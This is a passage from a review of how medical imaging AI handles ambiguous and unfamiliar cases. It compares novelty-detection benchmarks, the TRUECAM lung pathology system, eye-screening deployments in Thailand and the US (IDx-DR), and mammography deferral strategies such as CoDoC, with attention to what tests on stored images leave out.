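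| ViM (features and raw scores) | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 51% |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 92% |

Detectors based on features did much better than those based on label probabilities. On ImageNet photographs, the reverse was mostly true, so a developer who relied on tests with everyday photographs would probably choose a poor detector for a hospital.

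Label probabilities can be higher for novel inputs than for familiar ones, as they were in the surgery task. When the network labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average probability was 79% for instruments in familiar frames and 94% for unfamiliar robotic instruments. The features of these robotic instruments lay close to those of real graspers. Detectors based on label probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.34 on this dataset, far worse than chance.

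Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors suit medical images because these images vary less than everyday photographs and fall into fewer classes, which may make their features cluster more tightly. They didn't test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the familiar images were hard to classify. The cell task deliberately includes lookalikes, and the network for Alzheimer's disease had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of only 74 out of 100. If the networks were unsure about many familiar images, low confidence would be a poor sign of novelty. The benchmark can't confirm this because it doesn't report false alarms separately for misclassified familiar images.

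The leading detector's result is also less impressive than it looks. The detector measures the Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and weights the layers using examples of novel images. Those examples came from the same collections as the test images, and Lee and Kang found that this can inflate results.

Gutbrod and colleagues also fault the detector for relying heavily on differences in how images were made. Its early layers respond to edges and colours, which change with the scanner and the stain. It almost perfectly separated a set of slides that differed from the training data in species, cell type, scanner and laboratory. It did much worse on a set from the same scanner and laboratory that differed only in cell type. A new disease photographed on the hospital's usual equipment would resemble the second set.

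Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, found that a detector can do well at spotting novel scans without a neural network. They tested six existing methods on two tasks, outlining lung nodules in chest CT and a benign tumour of the hearing nerve in brain MRI. With the threshold set to keep 95% of familiar scans, the best existing method accepted an average of 31% of novel ones, and softmax entropy accepted about 80%.

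The researchers then built a simpler detector. It counts how many points in a scan have each level of brightness, compresses the counts into a shorter list of numbers, and measures the distance to the most similar training scan. It accepted 25% of novel scans on average, slightly fewer than the best existing method. Many of the differences between collections must therefore be visible in brightness alone.

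Changes that were easy to detect were not necessarily harmful. For each change, the next table shows how much the quality of the outlines fell, measured by their overlap with the correct ones (1 is perfect), and the share of novel scans that the best detector for that change missed.

| Novel scans | Overlap on familiar scans | Overlap on novel scans | Novel scans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT from other scanners | 0.50 | 0.18 | 73% |
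| Abdominal CT | 0.50 | 0.03 | 13% |
| Brain MRI from other scanners | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Brain MRI of another tumour | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0% |

Detection was perfect for the brain scans, on which the network still worked well, and worst for chest scans from other scanners, on which it mostly failed. A hospital using these detectors would reject many usable brain scans and accept many badly outlined chest scans. Vasiliuk and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own test, in which healthy brains count as novel because every training scan contained a tumour. A network that outlines nothing in a healthy brain is correct, so rejecting the scan should arguably count as a detector error.

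### Removing ambiguous tissue before looking for novelty

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRUECAM, a system that handles ambiguity and novelty in separate steps. It analyzes slides to distinguish two common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which call for different treatment. A slide is too large for a network to process whole, so the system divides it into hundreds or thousands of small tiles. During training, every tile gets the label of the whole slide, although many show only normal tissue, which looks the same whichever cancer the patient has.

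In its main version, the system works as follows:

1. A network with spectral normalisation, the constraint also used in DDU, turns each tile into features. Its last layer is a Gaussian process, which gives higher uncertainty to tiles far from the training data.
2. The researchers sort the training tiles into three clusters by their features. One contains mostly adenocarcinoma, one mostly squamous cell carcinoma, and the third a mixture. They discard the mixed cluster, about two thirds of all tiles, and train a new network on the rest.
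3. For a new slide, the system discards tiles that fall in the mixed cluster. It computes a novelty score from the others and rejects the slide as out of scope if the score is too high.
4. If the slide passes, conformal prediction returns one cancer type or both. Both means that the system abstains and a pathologist decides.

A pathologist who examined tiles from two slides found that the ambiguous ones showed inflamed normal lung, connective tissue, dead tissue or damage from slide preparation. These tiles were familiar, but they were ambiguous in the strict sense because no expert could tell the cancer type from them.

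Zhang and colleagues tested novelty detection with slides from 631 patients who had other cancers. About two thirds had bladder cancer, which can look much like lung cancer under a microscope. The novelty score that worked best for this network was based on label probabilities and rose when the tiles' labels were uncertain.

| Version | AUROC for novel slides |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.876 |
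| With spectral normalisation and Gaussian process | 0.898 |
| With ambiguous tiles also removed | 0.949 |

The last step brought the largest gain. This is some of the most direct evidence from medical images that ambiguous familiar material interferes with novelty detection, although the comparison also includes the effect of retraining the network on cleaner tiles. The evidence concerns ambiguous parts of a slide, however, and the test didn't measure how often the system rejected a whole slide as novel because the patient's cancer was hard to classify.

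With a target of 95% coverage, the system also cut the number of misclassified patients in the test set from 14 to fewer than 4, while abstaining on about 15. As usual with conformal prediction, the error rate among definite answers could exceed the overall limit. In a version without tile removal, it was 1.9% when the limit was 1%.

Coverage fell to 48% when half the slides were novel and the system had no novelty detector. That is about half of 95%, as expected, because neither label can be right for a novel slide. TRUECAM therefore adds a correction that returns more two-label sets when some novel slides are likely to go undetected, which kept average coverage near 95%. But a two-label set is still wrong for a slide of bladder cancer, so the correction restores the average only by returning both labels for more lung slides.

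Which novelty score works best depends on the network. In versions of TRUECAM built on two large pathology models, a score based on distance from the training data had AUROCs of 0.967 and 0.984, compared with 0.882 and 0.750 for the one based on label probabilities.

All these figures come from the preprint. The journal version appeared in June 2026, and Technology Networks' *New Framework Renders AI Trustworthy for Cancer Subtyping* reports that the tests now include slides from a Hong Kong hospital and cancers of the breast, brain and kidney.

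### Predicting disagreement between doctors

Another way to find ambiguous cases is to train a network to predict when doctors will disagree. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) does this with photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. Patients with grade 3 or above need a specialist. Most photographs were graded by one to three doctors, and on more than 20% the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

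The usual method is to train a classifier to predict the grades and then measure how spread out its probabilities are. Raghu and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the disagreement itself, which they define as the chance that two randomly chosen grades differ:

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of doctors who choose grade $k$.

They proved that the usual method overestimates disagreement when doctors have information the network lacks, such as a patient's medical history. Suppose the same photograph could come from two equally common kinds of patient. Doctors who know the history all give grade 1 to the first kind and grade 3 to the second, so they never disagree, and $U$ is 0 in both cases. A classifier that sees only the photograph correctly gives each grade a probability of 0.5, which makes $U$ equal to 0.5. A network trained on the disagreement itself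 would learn the correct value, 0.

Direct prediction did somewhat better in practice too. The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each method.

| Task | Classifier's spread | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Find photographs on which doctors disagree | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Find photographs with widely differing grades | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| Find photographs on which the majority grade differs from a panel's consensus | 0.790 | 0.810 |

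For the last task, three doctors had graded each photograph separately and then discussed it until they agreed. Raghu and colleagues also ranked these photographs by how far the individual grades were from the consensus. Direct prediction ranked them about as well as five doctors' grades would have, and the classifier ranked them about as well as four doctors' grades would have.

Predicted disagreement is still different from ambiguity. In the example of the two kinds of patient, the doctors agree but the photograph alone is ambiguous, so a system that sees only the photograph should not give a confident grade. Doctors can also disagree about a photograph that is not ambiguous. Individual grades for one photograph in the study varied widely, but the panel settled on grade 1, which suggests that some of the doctors had made mistakes. A second opinion would help there, but a patient whose photograph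 is ambiguous would need a further test.

Direct prediction also does not protect against novel inputs. The network learned from photographs of the same kind as the test images, and nothing in its training determines what it should predict for an eye disease that was absent from those photographs. A clinic would need a separate novelty detector, and Raghu and colleagues did not test direct prediction together with one.

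### What tests on stored images leave out

Researchers often remove the strangest images before testing. Raisuddin and colleagues excluded wrist X-rays that showed implants or were too poor in quality to diagnose, which removed 47 of the first 1,000 fracture cases they collected for training and 3 of the 210 general test cases. A novelty detector would receive such images in an emergency department, so leaving them out makes both the classifier and the detector look more dependable than they would be there.

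Stored tests also contain a far higher proportion of novel cases than most clinics see. To catch 99% of novel slides, the main version of TRUECAM also had to reject 39% of familiar lung cancer slides. In an even mix of novel and familiar slides, 72% of rejections would be correct. But if a laboratory received 10,000 slides and only 100 were novel, TRUECAM would correctly reject 99 and wrongly reject about 3,860, so fewer than 3% of rejections would be correct. A pathologist would have to review nearly 4,000 slides, and stored tests don't measure how long that would take or how careful the review would be after the first few hundred wrong rejections.

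Most of these studies also treat a case as safe once the system has passed it to a person, but in the wrist study both radiologists missed the fracture in 12 of 20 challenging X-rays. If a system flagged such an X-ray, a radiologist who looked at it again might still miss the fracture. The patient would benefit only if the flag led to a CT scan, which involves more radiation than an X-ray. An X-ray flagged because it shows an implant may need only a radiologist's reading. The reason for a flag would therefore change what a doctor should do, but none of these studies gave doctors the flags to act on.

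Doctors may also ignore a correct warning or accept a wrong diagnosis because the system shows high confidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test TRUECAM with pathologists, who could overrule its answers, and that its effect on patients is unknown.

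## Trials and field studies in clinics

Flagging a case helps the patient only if it leads to something useful, such as a better photograph, a specialist's opinion or another test. Most research on systems that answer only when confident uses stored cases and decisions that doctors made years earlier, but studies of eye screening in Thailand and the United States followed real patients whose images a system rejected.

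### Refused eye photographs in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if doctors don't catch it early. In Thai clinics, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to specialists elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, found that nurses usually emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports waits of up to ten weeks and about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients.

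Over eight months, Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics to observe and interview nurses using Google's screening tool, which could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the images because they fell below its quality threshold. It had been trained on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

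When the tool refused an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when the tool refused images they thought showed no disease, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing them. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, each upload took 60 to 90 seconds.

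The nurses may sometimes have been wrong about the refused images, since most told Beede and colleagues that they could recognise retinopathy but not judge its severity. In *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians who work with heart scans also report being able to read images that software rejects.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that a blur or dark area may hide a feature the tool needs for a definite answer, and that clinicians differ in which images they can read. The label "ungradable" can therefore cover both ambiguous and novel images. If a blur hides a possible sign of disease, the image is ambiguous, and only a better photograph will help. If a dark corner hides nothing important, the image may be unlike the tool's training scans, and training on more such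 images could teach the tool to read it.

The researchers later changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the images the tool had refused, together with the patients' records, before referring anyone. This reduced the burden of each refusal without changing the tool. The reduction could be large in a national programme. Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million people. If the tool refused a fifth of them and every refusal led to an appointment, each of the 200 specialists would see 2,700 extra patients a year. There would be too few specialists to meet the demand, as there were too few remote assistants at Waymo during the power cut.

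Observation and interviews can show how refusals burden patients, but not how many patients are affected. A prospective study in the national screening programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and specialists checked every image. It reports that 31.5% were referred for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. This combined figure doesn't show how many patients needed an appointment only because their images were ungradable. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists more objective decisions about which images are ungradable as a possible benefit that remains an open question.

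### Trying again before refusing

Another eye-screening system, IDx-DR, gave no result for far fewer patients, partly because its operators could retake photographs. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a doctor interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a prospective trial with 900 participants at ten primary care practices. The operators had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. The manufacturer funded the trial, but an outside contractor kept the software locked until the trial ended.

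The procedure was as follows:

1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye.
2. A quality algorithm checks the area shown, focus, colour and exposure. If the photographs aren't good enough, it reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality.
3. The operator can make three attempts. If all three fail, the patient receives eyedrops that widen the pupils, and the operator can make three more.
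4. If these also fail, the system reports "insufficient image quality". Otherwise, it reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy.

Experts produced a reference diagnosis for 852 participants, and the system gave a result for 819 of them (96.1%). Only 65% of participants completed the procedure at the first attempt, so more than a third would have had no result if operators had stopped there. Cataracts made repeat attempts more likely, and 24% of participants needed the eyedrops.

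Of the 33 people the system refused, 10 (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of those it graded, so a refusal did not suggest a healthy eye. The table shows how the trial's results would change depending on how a clinic handled these people.

| What happens to the 33 people refused | People with the disease who are referred | People without it who are referred |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 173 of 198 (87%) | 65 of 621 (10%) |
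| All referred to a specialist | 183 of 208 (88%) | 88 of 644 (14%) |
| All sent home | 173 of 208 (83%) | 65 of 644 (10%) |

The trial's main accuracy figures exclude refused cases. A developer could improve such figures by refusing more of the difficult cases, so they mean little without the share of patients graded, which the trial reports alongside them.

A sharp photograph can pass the quality check and still show a disease the system has no label for, so the check does not detect novelty. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 26 had deposits or tissue loss of a kind seen in macular degeneration. The system reported that it had not detected retinopathy in 6 of the 11 and 13 of the 26. Those results may be correct for retinopathy, but a patient could take them to mean that the eye was healthy. The trial was not designed to measure accuracy on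 these other diseases.

### What the FDA authorisation covers

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The quality algorithm checks only the photographs, so staff have to make sure that a patient falls within these limits. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision, floaters or past retinal surgery, so its accuracy figures don't apply to patients with any of these problems, even if their photographs are perfect.

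Abràmoff and colleagues discussed the accuracy targets with the FDA in advance. The system had to find more than 85% of people with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. In 2020, MIT Technology Review wrote that the standards for FDA clearance and Europe's CE mark focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require evidence that patients did better. A system could meet such targets and still send many people on needless journeys, as Google's tool did in Thailand. The tool had a CE mark, which Thailand accepts.

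IDx-DR is now in wide use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the manufacturer's count of more than 1,000 clinics.

### Mammograms that software reads alone

In breast screening, the usual fallback is a reading by radiologists, which does not require the patient to make another trip. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the Dutch programme. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested a strategy in which software alone assesses the mammograms it is certain about and radiologists read the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the study, which appeared in the journal *Radiology*.

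The researchers ran the software on 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women from 2003 to 2018. They used half to set the thresholds and half to test them. For each examination, the software estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty was low, it cleared the woman or recalled her for further tests. The best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region.

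*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (2022) tested a simpler approach on 122,969 stored examinations from Norway. The software gave each examination a suspicion score from 1 to 10, with no separate measure of uncertainty. In one scenario it cleared examinations that scored 5 or less, and in another, all those that scored below 10. Two radiologists read the rest.

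In the table, the first number in each pair is for ordinary double reading and the second is for the new strategy.

| Strategy | Women recalled per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 | Reduction in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch: software decides when certain | 23.9, 23.6 | 6.7, 6.6 | 38% |
| Norwegian: software clears scores 1–5 | 32, 26 | 6.1, 6.0 | 50% |
| Norwegian: software clears scores 1–9 | 32, 12 | 6.1, 5.3 | At least 90% |

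The first two strategies found almost as many cancers as double reading. The third would have missed about 100 cancers that the radiologists had found. The Norwegian results suggest that a hospital can save radiologists a lot of reading without an uncertainty measure, although the two studies used different software and screened different women. A fair comparison would apply both strategies to the same examinations. The Dutch software also had a harder task because it could recall women as well as clear them, and it would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. AJMC's *AI assisted mammography practical applications* reports that Verboom and colleagues suggest a more cautious version, in which the software would read alone only those examinations with a low cancer probability and high certainty.

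The software's certainty separated easier examinations from harder ones. Its AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain examinations. Some of these examinations were probably ambiguous, in which case a second reading would not have settled them. Uncertainty was also more common for younger women with dense breasts, so a fallback for uncertain examinations would affect them more often than other women.

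Cancer was no more common in the examinations the software referred to radiologists as uncertain (8.6 per 1,000) than in those it classified with certainty (9.8 per 1,000), because it often classified cancers with certainty too. It wrongly cleared only one woman whose cancer the radiologists had found. One of the two original radiologists had also judged her mammogram normal, and the screening programme recalled her only after a further review.

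Because the strategy relies on entropy, it doesn't distinguish ambiguous examinations from novel ones. If the software gave an unfamiliar kind of examination a very low probability of disease, it would clear the woman without a radiologist reviewing it.

### Deferring when the clinician is likely to do better

Diagnostic software that is uncertain about a case has little reason to defer to a doctor who is more likely than the software to be wrong. CoDoC, a system from Google, accounts for this by learning which cases clinicians handle better than software does. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

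CoDoC sees only the diagnostic software's score, $z$, and never the image. To train it, a hospital needs past cases with the score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. Suppose the hospital gives a weight of $\lambda$ to the share of cancers found and $1 - \lambda$ to the share of healthy women correctly cleared. When the software would clear a woman, CoDoC hands her case to clinicians if

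$$\lambda\, p(z, \text{clinicians recall} \mid \text{cancer}) > (1 - \lambda)\, p(z, \text{clinicians recall} \mid \text{no cancer}).$$

The left side is the benefit from cancers that clinicians would catch at that score, and the right side is the harm from needless recalls. Suppose the two weights are equal and that, by reading the scans in a certain score range, clinicians would catch 2% of all cancers and recall 1.5% of all healthy women. CoDoC should then defer to the clinicians. If they would recall 3% of all healthy women, it should let the software clear the women in that range. When the software would recall a woman, CoDoC instead weighs the healthy women whom clinicians would clear against the cancers they would miss.

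Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women. It deferred some cases to the usual double reading and matched the programme's cancer detection, while recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The software therefore decided roughly two thirds of the cases alone. The paper's summary reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the figures in its results imply about 20%. In a US collection where one radiologist read each examination, CoDoC cut recalls from 159 to 88 per 1,000, with the same cancer detection and about half the readings.

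The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It reduced false positives for three of the programs. It gave no improvement for the two best, even when the researchers let it learn from the test cases and choose up to ten separate ranges of scores for which to defer cases to radiologists. No rule based on those two programs' scores could have helped much, because there was almost no score at which deferring to the radiologists would have improved the results.

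CoDoC can adapt to a new hospital if it has local cases to learn from. At a US screening centre whose patients were new to the diagnostic software, the software alone was less accurate. After training on local cases, CoDoC either found 6.9 percentage points more cancers than the centre's radiologists or correctly cleared 3.2 points more healthy women, depending on its settings, with 55% fewer readings. Even 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to outperform both the software and the radiologists. Local training helps with a change that affects many patients, but it doesn't protect against a single unfamiliar scan with a confident score, because the score is CoDoC's only input.

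Google DeepMind (2023) describes these test settings as hypothetical. A replay also assumes radiologists would make the same decisions as before if they saw only the cases software had left to them. They might read more carefully because the cases were difficult, or less carefully because they trusted the software to have caught the obvious cancers.

### Live mammograms and a panel of readers

In March 2026, Google published results from software running alongside Britain's breast screening programme. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that the software processed 9,266 cases at 12 sites in London. This part of the research was prospective, but the software's results did not affect anyone's care.

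The live system automatically checked whether each case was eligible. It also revealed a shift between the historical training data and the new mammograms, and the researchers adjusted the system's thresholds during the study as they monitored recall rates. Such monitoring can help a hospital detect that its images have changed, but it can't identify which patient's result is wrong. Xi and Golden don't report how many cases failed the eligibility check or what happened to them.

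A separate study used stored cases from 45,602 women but had 22 readers make new decisions. The software replaced the second reader, and panels of two people settled the cases that needed another opinion. The new workflow was about as accurate as the old one and needed an estimated 46% fewer human readings. The reduction was less than half because about 8.7% of cases, including those of women with breast implants, still needed two human readers. Engineers know about implants in advance, so a fixed rule can handle them, but unlike a novelty detector, such a rule cannot catch a problem that nobody anticipated.

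In 93 cases of cancer, the panels wrongly overruled the software's decision to recall the woman, even though they could see which areas it had marked. Most of these cancers had been hard to spot and were found only between screenings or at the next one. Handing a disputed case to people was therefore not always safer.

### What clinicians learn from a refusal

A refusal is more useful if it includes a reason. IDx-DR indicated whether the operator needed to correct the field of view or the image quality, so the operator could act at once. With the uncertainty score in the Dutch study or the deferral rule in CoDoC, a radiologist would know that the software had left the case to a person, but not whether the finding was ambiguous or the image was unfamiliar.

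Some manufacturers say that their products can make this distinction. Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells software for reading medical images, gives its own account in *Uncertainty and confidence in medical imaging AI*. Several models vote on each finding, and the software shows a score with a range around it. The company advises clinicians to interpret the range as follows:

- A low score with a narrow range means that the case is ambiguous, although the models have trained on many similar images.
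- A wide range, even with a high score, means that the models may not have seen enough similar cases and therefore disagree.

"Low" here presumably means barely above the threshold for reporting a finding, since a score near zero would normally mean the finding is absent. The advice has the known weaknesses of ensembles, whose models can agree on a wrong answer for an unfamiliar image or disagree about an ambiguous one. The company's account includes no trial of whether clinicians make better decisions when they see these ranges.

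Even fewer studies report outcomes separately for each reason a system deferred a case. The IDx-DR trial reports how many patients whose images the system refused to grade had retinopathy, but doesn't break this down by type of image problem. The Thai prospective study combines ungradable images with disease in its referral figure. The mammogram replays can compare examinations the system was certain about with those it was uncertain about, but they don't separate ambiguous examinations from unfamiliar ones.

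None of these studies measures how often a system in clinical use flags an ambiguous but familiar case as novel. A hospital could measure this by recording the reason for every flag and asking several specialists to independently judge the flagged cases and a random sample of accepted ones. It would need the random sample to estimate what share of all ambiguous cases the system flags, because the flagged cases alone would show only what share of flagged cases are ambiguous.
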